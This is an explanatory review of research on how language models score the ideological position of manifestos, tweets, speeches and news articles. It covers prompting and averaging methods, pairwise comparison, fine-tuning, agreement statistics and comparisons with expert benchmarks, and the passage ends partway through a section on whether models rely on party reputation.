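# How reliably language models classify the ideological position of texts

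## What does a language model do when it scores a text for ideology?

An ideological position is the place that a text, a politician or a party occupies on a defined political dimension. The most familiar dimension runs from left to right, but researchers also define narrower ones, such as support for environmental protection or for European integration. Political scientists have estimated positions from documents for decades to study elections, coalitions and how parties move over time. They now give much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. News publishers also use AI this way. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times added Insights, a feature that places opinion articles on the political spectrum. AI developers use the technique to check the political slant of their own models' answers.

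Nobody can observe a political position directly. Speeches, votes and manifestos (the programmes parties publish before an election) are behaviour that politicians choose with an audience in mind. *Computational Measurement of Political Positions* (Parschan and Jakob, 2025), a review of 25 scoring algorithms, quotes the political scientist Michael Laver, who described positions as "unobservable constructs buried deep in the brain." There is therefore no correct answer to check a score against. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher can only compare one estimate with another. Researchers usually compare a score with an expert benchmark, which is the average rating from a group of specialists. The specialists disagree a good deal; in one survey that Benoit and colleagues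 use, their ratings of a party typically had a standard deviation of 3.3 points on a scale from 1 to 20.

### Categories, scales and stances

Classifying a text means sorting it into a category. Insights uses five, which TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give 'Political Rating' Bias Meter* lists as Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right and Right. Scaling means placing the text at a point along a dimension, so that the distance between two texts has a meaning. Stance detection is narrower than either. It identifies a text's position toward one target, such as a politician, a bill or a claim, typically as "for", "against" or "neither". In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) distinguish an ideology, which is a shared system of beliefs that is stable across topics, from a stance, which belongs to one topic and varies from person to person. Sentiment is the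 positive or negative feeling in the wording, and it can differ from stance, as when a furious article about polluters favours a climate bill.

People easily confuse these tasks. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) describes a Los Angeles Times column in which Matt K. Lewis called callousness a central feature of the second Trump administration. Insights labelled the column "center-left". The column plainly takes a stance against one administration and its deportation policy. The ideological label is a further inference, and a conservative who disliked the same policy could have made the same criticism.

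The unit being scored matters as much as the task. *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (2026), a paper on training political classifiers, lists units from phrases and articles to social media users and whole news outlets, and politicians and parties can be scored too. The larger units have no single text, so researchers build their scores from smaller ones: a senator's from a sample of tweets, an outlet's from its articles, a party's from the sentences of its manifesto. Combining these scores is arithmetic, but assigning the larger unit's score to each of its texts is risky, because a left-wing party's manifesto contains plenty of sentences that any other party could have printed. Expert benchmarks add another mismatch, because experts rate a party from everything they know about it. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, point out that a specialist's view of how a party behaves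 can differ from what the party wrote.

Before language models, researchers either paid people to code manifestos sentence by sentence, as the Manifesto Project has done for more than three million sentences, or counted words. Wordscores, a counting method from 2003, compares a text's vocabulary with that of reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. Wordfish, from 2008, finds the main pattern of variation in the word counts without using reference texts.

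Some methods without such anchors have no way to determine which end of their scale is the left. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 scaling algorithms on manifestos, speeches and tweets and found that, for a number of them, between 19% and 53% of runs came out mirrored. A prompt removes much of that ambiguity by naming the two ends. Parschan also argues more broadly that a scaling method is a pipeline somebody has configured, so the name of the algorithm explains only part of how a score was produced. The same applies to language models, because the researcher still has many choices to make beyond naming the ends.

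### Asking for a number

The simplest procedure is to ask. The researcher splits a document into sentences and sends each one to the model with an instruction like this:

> Below is one sentence from a party manifesto. Where does it stand on economic policy, from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right), with 4 as the centre? If the sentence does not concern economic policy, answer NA. Give only the number or NA.
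>
> Sentence: "We will cut the tax on small firms by a third."

The model might return 6 for the first sentence. Suppose it returns NA, 5, NA and 4 for the next four. The researcher drops the two NAs and averages 6, 5 and 4, so this five-sentence manifesto gets a 5.

This is a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds several texts with their correct labels. In *How to train your stochastic parrot*, Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025) used a few-shot prompt to classify tweets about US Supreme Court rulings. It included an explanation of the ruling and six labelled tweets, two positive, two neutral and two negative, to avoid biasing the model toward one answer.

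It helps to know where the 6 comes from. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "Thank you. Have a nice", GPT-3 put 88.6% on "day". A score is a next token too. For the tax sentence the model might put 60% on "6", 30% on "5" and 10% on "4". Software that takes the likeliest token reports 6 and throws the rest away. One can instead keep it, and take the average of the scale points weighted by their probabilities:

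$$s = \frac{\sum_k k \cdot P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the points of the scale and $P(k)$ is the probability of the token for that point. The tax sentence now scores 5.5. Ornstein and colleagues used a similar method with GPT-3. For each sentence, they subtracted the probability of "liberal" from the probability of "conservative", then averaged the differences over the manifesto.

The reason to weight scores by probability is heaping, in which a model returns a few numbers often and the rest of the scale rarely. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used models from 2024 to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B rated most of them 1 or 8. Training data may explain part of this. In one large public training set, "25 percent" occurs about five million times, and "24 percent" or "26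 percent" about one million. Weighting reduces heaping only where the model spreads its probability over several numbers, which this Llama model hardly did. Many commercial services also reveal few or no token probabilities, so the method can't be used with some of the most widely used models.

The NA rule is probably the most consequential line in the prompt. Corti and Siraj, who had three models score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, distinguish "null" (the sentence is about something else) from zero (the sentence is about the environment and takes a neutral or hostile line). If they counted off-topic sentences as zero when measuring position, a party that wrote mostly about pensions would look hostile to the environment. They therefore calculate a party's position as the average over only the sentences that concern the issue. They calculate salience, the weight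 the party gives the issue, as the average over all sentences, with off-topic ones counted as zero.

Here the model itself selects the sentences that concern the issue. GPT-4o marked about 4% of the sentences as relevant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25%. The three averages for one party are therefore based on quite different selections from the same manifesto.

### Summarising first, then scoring

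A model that scores single sentences lacks their context, and one that scores a whole 150-page manifesto may miss the two sentences that matter. Benoit and colleagues instead had a model score summaries. For each of 235 manifestos in 21 languages, a model wrote a separate English summary of 300 to 400 words on each of six issues, including immigration, economic policy and the environment. A model then scored each summary from 1 to 7, using a prompt that described in words what each point meant, or returned NA if the summary contained no clear position.

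They did this with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote a summary and then scored all three summaries, giving nine scores. A second round, with three scored examples in the prompt (one each from the left, centre and right), brought the total to 18. The final position is the mean of the numeric scores among those 18.

The reasons for this design come partly from trial runs. Scoring the full document without a summary gave worse results and far more NAs, many apparently because the model missed passages that were there. An 11-point scale with descriptions only at its two ends did worse than the seven-point scale, which describes every point. A person can also check the summary, which matters when the researcher cannot read the original language.

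The summary can also introduce a position that the party never wrote down. When a manifesto said nothing explicit on an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to note the gap and then infer a likely position from the party's general orientation. Claude's and Gemini's summaries more often just noted the gap, and the issue was then scored NA. Benoit and colleagues leave users to decide whether they want such inferences, which look like a defect if the goal is to learn about the text rather than the party.

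### Comparing pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two things is bigger than to say how big each one is. The pairwise procedure applies this to models. The researcher shows the model two texts, asks which is further to the right, records the winner and repeats this for many pairs. A statistical model then turns the wins into a scale. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each text $i$ a hidden score $z_i$:

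$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

A text's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Texts with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The software searches for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

*Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (Wu, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) used pairwise comparison with GPT-3.5 to measure how much aversion tweets expressed toward Republicans or Democrats. The model first answered fixed questions about each tweet, such as what it was about, which party it focused on and whether it expressed dislike of that party. The answers were then compared in pairs, with a tie counting as half a win for each tweet. Wu and colleagues preferred comparison because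 they couldn't see how a model calibrates a score it gives directly, while a Bradley–Terry score at least comes from a stated formula. Licht and colleagues later found that weighted direct scores did as well as pairwise comparison or better when they prompted newer models, so the advantage that human raters get from comparing pairs may not carry over to language models.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Because 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs, researchers compare only a sample of them. Models can also favour whichever text comes first, so Licht and colleagues ran each pair in both orders to cancel this out.

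Adding 10 to every $z$ in the formula changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural centre. Pairwise scores can show that one editorial is to the right of another, but showing that either is centrist requires an outside reference point.

### Training on human labels

The last procedure changes the model itself. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples that people have already labelled, until its outputs match theirs as closely as possible. The models are often small by current standards. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, started from models that convert a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on top of them to output "left", "right" or "other". Their material was more than a million sentences from 1,005 manifestos that Manifesto Project coders had labelled. A standard formula,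 known as RILE (for right–left), then turns the counts into a position between −1 and +1:

$$\text{RILE} = \frac{R - L}{R + L + O}$$

$R$, $L$ and $O$ are the numbers of right, left and other sentences. A manifesto with 200 right, 100 left and 700 other sentences scores 0.1. If the party adds 1,000 sentences with no ideological content, the score falls to 0.05, and the party seems to have moved toward the centre without changing any policy. Under Corti and Siraj's rule, which drops such sentences, the score would not have changed. The two rules measure different things under the same name, and neither is exactly wrong.

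Golub and Padó also tested a version that skips the labels. It splits the manifesto into long chunks, predicts a score for each chunk directly and averages the scores. Licht and colleagues show that one can also fine-tune a model on pairs of texts, by training it to give the higher score to whichever text people picked in each comparison. The trained model then scores single texts without further comparisons.

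A fine-tuned model learns the definition of left and right used by whoever labelled its training sentences. A prompted model relies on the definition in the prompt and, where the prompt is vague, on associations it learned in training.

### Measuring agreement

A model's scores are reliable if repeated measurements of the same text agree, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. A model that gives every text a 4 is perfectly reliable, but its scores are useless because they don't distinguish one text from another. Reliability is easier to test than validity, by scoring the same texts again, or with another model, and comparing the results.

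Showing that a score is valid requires outside evidence. The most common kind is convergent evidence, which shows that the score agrees with another respected measure, usually the expert benchmark. Benoit and colleagues add a predictive test for documents that no expert has rated. Theories of coalition government imply that a coalition's agreed policy should lie somewhere between the positions of its member parties, since otherwise all of them would gain by moving it. The test measures how often a set of scores fits this pattern.

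Several statistics express agreement, and they reward different things.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, while Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, compares only their order.

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right category. It can be high even for a classifier that ignores the text. If 90 of 100 articles are centrist, answering "centre" every time gives 90% accuracy.

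F1 guards against this because it is calculated for one category at a time. For the right-wing category, precision ($P$) is the share of texts the model called right-wing that are right-wing, and recall ($R$) is the share of right-wing texts that the model called right-wing. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Researchers often average F1 over the categories.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, as if all the ratings had been shuffled among the texts. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. It has versions for unordered categories, ranks and numbers, and the choice of version affects the result.

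A small invented example shows how much these can differ. Experts and a model rate the same five texts on a seven-point scale, where 1 to 3 is left, 4 is centre and 5 to 7 is right.

| Text | Experts | Model | Experts' category | Model's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | left | left |
| B | 3 | 4 | left | centre |
| C | 4 | 5 | centre | right |
| D | 5 | 6 | right | right |
| E | 6 | 7 | right | right |

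The correlation is a perfect 1 on either version, even though the model places every text one point too far to the right. It therefore labels the centrist text right-wing and a mildly left-wing text centrist. Accuracy on the three categories is 60%. F1 is 0.80 for "right", 0.67 for "left" and zero for "centre", an average of 0.49. Alpha is 0.80 if the ratings are treated as numbers, because a one-point error is small on this scale. If the seven points are treated as unrelated categories, alpha drops to about −0.10, slightly worse than chance, because the model never gave the same score as the experts. If the model returns the same five scores when run again, its reliability is perfect despite these errors.

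The shift doesn't matter to researchers who only want to know which of two parties is further right. But if it leads a news site to print "Center Right" above a column, that label is wrong even if the correlation is high.

Real measurements show the same pattern. Corti and Siraj compared their models' scores for 25 parties with those of an expert survey and found rank correlations of 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. But on the same 0-to-5 scale, the models placed the parties 0.74 and 0.83 points greener than the experts did. Corti and Siraj attribute the gap mainly to the difference between promises and conduct, since parties write manifestos to win votes. That is plausible, but some of the gap must come from the models, because all three processed identical sentences and their average gaps on climate change still ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points.

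Errors can also compress a scale rather than shift it. Golub and Padó's classifier mislabelled more than 30% of the sentences that human coders had marked left or right, largely because "other" dominates the training data. The resulting manifesto scores usually fell on the correct side of zero but too close to it, so radical parties looked more moderate than they are. The scores largely preserved the order of the parties, which is all that the reported rank correlation measures.

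Licht and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the typical size of the errors alongside the correlation. In their test on campaign advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the texts about equally well when the prompt included five examples, but Llama's errors were clearly larger because its scores bunched near the two ends of the scale. Either model could be used to rank the advertisements, but Qwen would be better for measuring how far apart they are.

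## How closely do model scores match those of human experts?

A model's agreement with experts means little unless we know how well the experts agree with each other. The Manifesto Project's published data can't be used to measure this because nearly every manifesto is labeled only once, by a single coder, as Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) point out in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*. They therefore had trained coders label sample texts for which the project had official labels, and compared the coders' choices with one another and with those labels. They found misclassification throughout the coding scheme and recommended greatly simplifying it.

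Benoit and colleagues, two of whom ran that experiment, put its typical reliability scores at 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) calculated from the coders' labels that coders agreed on the exact category 47% of the time for a British text and 60% of the time for one from New Zealand.

McDonald and Budge defend the project in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, arguing that its party positions have held up across a wide range of research. They also argue that one of the two existing estimates of random error greatly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. Their view is compatible with the coding experiment, because a position built from a thousand sentences can be fairly steady even if the coder got many of them wrong.

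Benoit and colleagues contrast the figure of 0.3 to 0.5 for human coders with the agreement among their own three language models, whose Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.9 on four of six issues. The comparison favors the models, because people would also agree more on the task the models were given. The models scored a short summary about one issue from 1 to 7, while the human coders had to choose among more than fifty categories for each sentence.

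### The expert ceiling

In expert surveys, specialists place each party on the scale directly instead of coding sentences. The median number of experts per party was 16 in one of the surveys that Benoit and colleagues use and 12 in the other main series. The average rating varies much less than individual ratings do, with a median standard error of 0.75 points on the 20-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of 3.3 for individual ratings.

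Some experts also decline to answer. Of 58 who responded about British parties, at least 54 placed the Conservatives on each issue, but only 29 placed Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, on immigration. The party may have had no immigration policy, or the experts may not have known it. The published average normally doesn't show that half of the experts skipped the question.

Benoit and colleagues simulated a second survey to find out how well it would reproduce the first. They split each country's experts at random into two groups, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean correlation was around 0.90 for most issues, and lower for the environment and decentralisation.

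The ceiling on a model's correlation with the expert averages is about 0.90, because those averages depend partly on which experts happened to answer, and no model can predict that. A different dozen experts would have produced slightly different averages, so even a model that did the job exactly as well as a new panel would correlate with the original panel only at about that level.

Model scores can exceed this ceiling, though, because the simulation compares two noisy scores, each based on only half the experts. If a model's scores had no random error, only the experts' side of the comparison would be noisy. On economic policy, the two halves correlate at 0.88. If experts err independently of each other, that implies a reliability of about 0.94 for the full panel, and a noiseless score could then correlate with the panel's score at about 0.97. A model can therefore pass 0.90 by being less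 noisy than half a panel, without using any information the experts lack.

### Manifestos in 21 languages

Benoit and colleagues then compared the experts with their language models, using the averages of up to 18 scores described earlier. These are the correlations with the expert averages for the 235 manifestos, beside the ceiling from the simulation:

| Issue | Two halves of an expert panel | Models and experts |
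|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Social policy | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.49 |

On the first three issues, the models agree with the experts about as well as a second group of experts would. They come close to that level on the environment and fall a little short of it on the European Union. On the first four issues, the distribution of model scores also closely resembles that of expert scores, so there is little sign of a general shift between the two, which a correlation would not show.

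Scores calculated from the Manifesto Project's human labels did worse on every issue. On economic policy, their correlation with the experts was below 0.6. This is probably largely because counting labels does not measure how strong a statement is. Benoit and colleagues compare a Liberal Democrat promise of an independent review to set a living wage with a line in which Marx likens capital to a vampire. Both are pro-worker, so each adds one point to a count of pro-worker sentences.

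The models returned NA for 31% of the scores on immigration and 28% on social policy, against 6% on the environment. The strong results on immigration and social policy therefore rest on fewer scores per manifesto, and they exclude manifestos for which every model returned NA. Returning NA is reasonable when a manifesto does not address a topic, but a researcher who needs a position for every party will have to fill the gaps, and the 0.89 does not measure how accurate those added positions would be.

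Decentralisation, the question of how much power should move from the centre to the regions, is the issue where model scores clearly fail to match the experts'. The experts spread the parties over the whole scale, but the manifestos hardly vary, since nearly all of them favour some decentralisation. The Manifesto Project's human coders also labelled very few sentences as favouring centralisation. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the experts know about positions that parties prefer to leave out of their manifestos. Environmental policy has a milder version of the same problem, because few parties campaign against the environment.

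The human coding makes this explanation convincing, but it covers only part of the gap. In the first of two full runs, the correlation on decentralisation depended heavily on which model had written the summaries. It was between 0.41 and 0.50 with Claude's summaries, 0.32 to 0.39 with Gemini's and 0.21 to 0.29 with GPT-4o's, although all three had read the same manifestos. GPT-4o tended to infer a position where the text had none, and only 1% of the scores based on its summaries were missing on this issue, against 20% for Claude's. These inferred positions may have added noise, although the comparison isn't exact, because each correlation covers a somewhat different set of manifestos.

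Benoit and colleagues treat the weak result on decentralisation as evidence against memorisation, because a model that simply remembered the published expert scores should have done well there too. They also cite a test in which removing party names from the summaries barely changed the scores.

### A test without experts

The coalition test mentioned earlier needs no expert ratings. If a government's two member parties score 2.5 and 4.1 on economic policy, a joint programme at 3.4 passes and one at 4.6 fails.

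Benoit and colleagues scored 23 coalition agreements and their member parties. Across the six issues, the language models placed the agreement within the parties' range in 64% of cases, compared with 38% for scores based on human sentence labels. The gap was largest on the environment, at 78% for the models and 18% for the human labels. On decentralisation, the human labels did better, at 61% compared with 43% for the models.

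This test is useful evidence because nobody had published positions for these agreements on the six issues, so the models could not have memorised the answers. It is also fairly easy to pass. If one partner scores 2 and another 6, almost any programme passes. A method that pushed every agreement toward the middle of the scale would also tend to pass, since many coalitions have partners on both sides of the middle. A failure isn't always a mistake, because all the partners may have promised voters something unworkable and then dropped it from the joint programme, as Benoit and colleagues note. The test does support a comparison between two methods, in which the models have a clear lead on five of the six issues.

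### Do models beat the experts?

In a 2026 summary for the American Journal of Political Science, Benoit and colleagues claim in a heading that language models can locate policy positions "Better Than Experts". In the text below it, they make the weaker claim that the correlations approach the level expected between two expert surveys.

The study doesn't support the heading. It scores models by their correlation with the average expert rating, so a model can at best match the experts. Any difference from that average counts against the model, even if the model's rating is more accurate.

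The rest of the evidence doesn't show how closely model scores match those of experts either. In the coalition test, the models beat human sentence coding, but no expert panel took part. On decentralisation, there is a good case that the models describe the manifestos better than the experts do, but the experts were asked where the parties stood, not what the manifestos said. The experts may well be right about the parties' positions and the manifestos misleading.

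Experts differ so much that an average of 18 model scores probably tracks the panel more closely than one randomly chosen member would. Benoit and colleagues call matching a single expert "a very soft target". The method could be useful even if it doesn't outperform experts, because it costs much less. The full run took three days and cost about $1,100, while the researchers estimate that equivalent expert surveys would cost about $525,000.

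### The first GPT-4 studies

The idea that models outperform people at this work comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) review several of them in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*. Törnberg found that ChatGPT labelled social media messages faster than human annotators and, in some cases, more accurately and reliably. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported accuracy about 25% higher than that of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), averaged over four datasets. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), whom Li and Fang cite, found close agreement between language models and expert coders on political texts.

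*Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (Ncib, 2025) describes Törnberg's task as detecting political affiliation, at which GPT-4 beat both human coders and classifiers trained for the purpose. A politician's party is a matter of record, so we can check whether a model identified it more accurately than people did. The same claim about ideological position would be much harder to defend, because there is no such record to check against.

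Puschmann and Meyer cite two other early studies with less favorable results. One found fair agreement between models and people across many social science tasks, though often too little for models to replace people. In the other, models labeled texts about the war in Ukraine neutral more often than human coders did. Few people would now choose the models tested, but the early studies did show that a general chatbot could handle short political texts without being trained for the task. Later research has mostly examined finer distinctions and harder benchmarks.

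### Tweets, votes and speeches

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) asked models to score each tweet or sentence from 0 to 100, then averaged the scores for each person or document. They tested models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Cohere on four kinds of material, and the best models' scores had correlations above 0.90 with the benchmarks.

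The first set was 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, all published after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used, so that model could not have seen them. For the benchmark, 597 people recruited online rated 30 tweets each, without being given a definition of left or right. On a single tweet, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more of these raters. Scoring the whole set with GPT-4 cost $1.50, and the human ratings cost £1,626.

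The second set has the most independent benchmark of the four, because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a text. Le Mens and Gallego scored a random sample of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators, and compared each senator's average with the position that political scientists calculate from the senator's votes. The averages followed these positions closely, and more closely than the results of classifiers trained on about a million congressional tweets did.

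The third set was 18 British manifestos from *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), which showed that a large number of non-experts can produce results comparable to those of experts. The fourth was a European Parliament debate about state subsidies, with 36 speeches in ten languages. The models read each sentence in its original language, while the human benchmark came from crowd workers reading official translations in six languages. GPT-4o did best on this set, but Le Mens and Gallego warn that accuracy still varied between languages. Researchers comparing countries could mistake this variation for a political difference.

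A correlation above 0.90 is less impressive when the texts come from two parties that are far apart. A program that gave 25 to every Democratic senator and 75 to every Republican, regardless of what they wrote, would produce scores that correlate strongly with the voting record, but it couldn't distinguish a moderate Republican from a radical one. Le Mens and Gallego therefore also calculated correlations within each party. The best models' scores still correlated with the benchmark, and on tweets their advantage over the trained classifiers was largest in these within-party comparisons.

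Ncib had GPT-4o label the economic sentences in the same 18 British manifestos as left-wing, right-wing or neutral, and calculated each manifesto's position from the ratio of right-wing to left-wing sentences. The correlation with the expert coders was 0.97 overall, but within parties it was 0.98 for Labour, 0.63 for the Liberal Democrats and 0.09 for the Conservatives.

The 0.09 should be interpreted cautiously because each party has only six manifestos in the set, and the Conservative figure was 0.84 when Ncib used the crowd's ratings as the benchmark instead. Using three labels also discards the difference between a mildly and a strongly right-wing sentence, which the 0-to-100 scale keeps. Still, the data give very little support for using these scores to describe how the Conservatives moved between 1987 and 2010, as a researcher who saw only the 0.97 might do.

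### Single news articles

So far, the good results have mostly been for parties, politicians and long documents. A feature like Insights has to label a single article, and for that task the evidence and many of the benchmarks are weaker.

News datasets often give each article the rating of the outlet that published it, so a few hundred ratings can cover millions of articles. This may be adequate for some purposes. Puschmann and Meyer, for example, describe a study that measured American and Polish internet users' exposure to partisan news by matching the sites they visited with a list of outlet scores. But outlet ratings are a poor test of whether a model can classify an article by its content. A plain report of a council meeting is labelled right-wing if a right-wing paper printed it, and a model that calls it neutral is marked wrong. A classifier trained on such labels can also do well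 by recognising a paper's house style.

Staff at AllSides, an American company that rates media bias, label individual articles as left, centre or right through several rounds of review. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, tested models on 9,830 of these articles and compared their answers with the staff labels using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 50 out of 100 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 55. Random guessing among three equally common categories would score about 33.

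After fine-tuning on AllSides labels, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72. The size of the increase suggests that much of the original error came from a difference in definitions. AllSides has its own boundaries for the centre, which the model could learn from examples but could not infer from the words "left", "centre" and "right". The model may also have learned shortcuts that happen to work on this collection. The score measures agreement with one company's raters, and the same model might agree less with another's.

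These models are from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was small even then, so a current model may do better without training. But even a stronger model would need to be given AllSides' boundaries. The consensus procedure makes it hard to say what a good score would be. A score of 72 is close to the best one could hope for if two AllSides raters working alone would agree on only three articles in four, but it leaves a lot of room for improvement if they would nearly always agree.

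Puschmann and Meyer's experiment suggests that the difficulty of the question matters at least as much as the choice of model. They compared five classifiers' output on German news with 36,320 human coding decisions. Smaller and cheaper models did well at deciding whether an article was political and which issues it covered. The large language models were better at identifying the article's stance on climate policy, provided the prompt included suitable instructions.

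### Fifty-six categories

Li and Fang tested a much finer distinction with ManifestoBench, a benchmark of 150,000 sentences or parts of sentences from 513 recent manifestos in 32 languages. The model has to assign each one to one of 56 categories, and its answer is correct if it matches the choice of the Manifesto Project's coder. The categories belong to seven broad domains, such as the economy or welfare, so researchers can also see whether a wrong answer was at least in the right domain.

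Four inexpensive models picked the exact category for 21% to 34% of the texts and the right domain for 38% to 57%. Four stronger ones, tested on a subset of 30,000, did better:

| Model | Exact category | Right domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 53% |

These models are from 2026, so age doesn't explain the low scores. Random guessing would score 2%. ManifestoBERTa, a small model that the Manifesto Project trained on its own labels, scored 52% on a separate subset, far higher than the four inexpensive models did on the same texts.

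When Li and Fang also gave the inexpensive models the correct domain and listed only the categories within it, accuracy rose to between 50% and 55%. So even when a model is told that a sentence is about the economy, it often picks a different economic category than the project's coders would. Some of the distinctions are conventions that coders have to learn. The most common mistake for all eight models was to label criticism of economic growth as environmental protection. In three of the four model families, the stronger model made this mistake more often than the cheaper one, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow a codebook more closely.

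The effect of such mistakes depends on how the researcher uses the categories. Several models confused incentives for business with market regulation. Both categories belong to the economy domain, so a domain-level check would count the answer as correct. But the RILE formula counts incentives as right and regulation as left, so confusing them moves the party's score in the wrong direction.

The best model scored 48% and the human coders 47% and 60%, but the conditions differ too much to conclude that they perform equally well. The human figures come from two English-language texts, while four fifths of ManifestoBench is in other languages. Li and Fang also included rare categories far more often than they occur in real manifestos, and showed the models each sentence without the surrounding text. Most of the official labels reflect only one coder's judgment, so some of the models' "errors"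 must be cases in which a second coder would have agreed with the model. Finding out how many would require people to label these sentences again.

### Why averages look better than single scores

A model can misclassify a third or a half of the sentences and still place parties almost exactly where experts do. In Ncib's study, GPT-4o's F1 scores on single sentences were 0.66 for left, 0.64 for neutral and 0.68 for right, but the same labels, added up by manifesto, correlated at 0.97 with expert scores.

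The explanation is ordinary statistics. Treat the score of one sentence as the party's position plus an error. The error includes the model's mistakes, and also the fact that one sentence is rarely typical of a whole manifesto. Write $V_t$ for the variance of the true positions across parties and $V_e$ for the variance of the errors. The reliability of a single score is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between parties:

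$$\rho = \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_e}$$

If the errors are independent of each other, averaging $n$ sentences divides the error variance by $n$ and leaves the true variance alone. The reliability of the average is then

$$\rho_n = \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_e/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the error variance is four times the true variance, a single sentence's score has a reliability of 0.2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten sentence scores then has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of fifty has 0.93. A manifesto often has many hundreds of sentences.

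Averaging ratings also makes human benchmarks more reliable. In Le Mens and Gallego's tweet study, each tweet received about 20 ratings, and the averages had a reliability of 0.92, which implies a reliability of only around 0.4 for a single rater.

For the same reason, a high correlation for parties is no evidence that the labels on individual sentences are good. This may not matter to someone comparing parties, but averaging doesn't help someone who wants to pick out the radical sentences in a speech or label one newspaper column. They have to rely on the accuracy for single items.

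The formula also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a model recognises the party and shifts every sentence's score slightly toward that party's reputation, or scores blunt writing as radical, part of the error is common to every sentence in the manifesto, and averaging can't remove it.

Averaging becomes much less accurate when the sentences of a manifesto share even a small part of their error. In the example above, suppose that the true variance is 1, the error variance is 4, and a tenth of the error variance, 0.4, is common to all the sentences of a manifesto. If the errors were fully independent, the average of fifty sentences would correlate with the true positions at 0.96. With the shared error, the correlation is 0.82, and it would reach only 0.85 with an unlimited number of sentences. A researcher who tested reliability by comparing random halves of each manifesto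 would still get about 0.95, because both halves contain the same shared error. A comparison with experts might also miss the problem, because the shared error makes the model agree with them more if they too rely on the party's reputation.

Averaging over several models has the same limit. In the first run by Benoit and colleagues, a single model's score for a single summary correlated on average at 0.66 with the experts' scores on the environment, and the mean of all 18 scores correlated at 0.75. On social policy, averaging raised the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.90. The three models' scores on social policy correlated with each other at more than 0.96, so their errors about a party were mostly the same.

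## Does the model score the text or what it knows about the author?

A model can score a manifesto correctly by using the text in the prompt or by using what it learned in training about the party that wrote it. Newspapers and encyclopedias often describe the Austrian Greens as left-wing, so a model that recognises the party could score its manifesto correctly with little use of the text.

In practice a score may mix the two. Write $t$ for the position expressed in the text, $r$ for the author's reputation and $w$ for the weight that reputation gets, from 0 to 1. The score is then roughly

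$$s = (1-w)\,t + w\,r$$

Most parties write roughly what their reputation suggests, so $t$ and $r$ are close and the score is about the same whatever $w$ is. Comparing the scores with an expert benchmark doesn't reveal $w$ either, because the experts' ratings rest largely on reputation. A model that ignored the text could therefore agree with the experts better than one that relied only on the text.

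### Scoring parties by name alone

Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, tested what GPT-3.5 recalled about European parties without showing it any text. They gave it the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. They asked about every pair seven times, kept the most common answer and turned the results into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model. For 2009, the model's scores correlated at 0.78 with an expert survey, but only at 0.44 with scores from human-coded manifestos.

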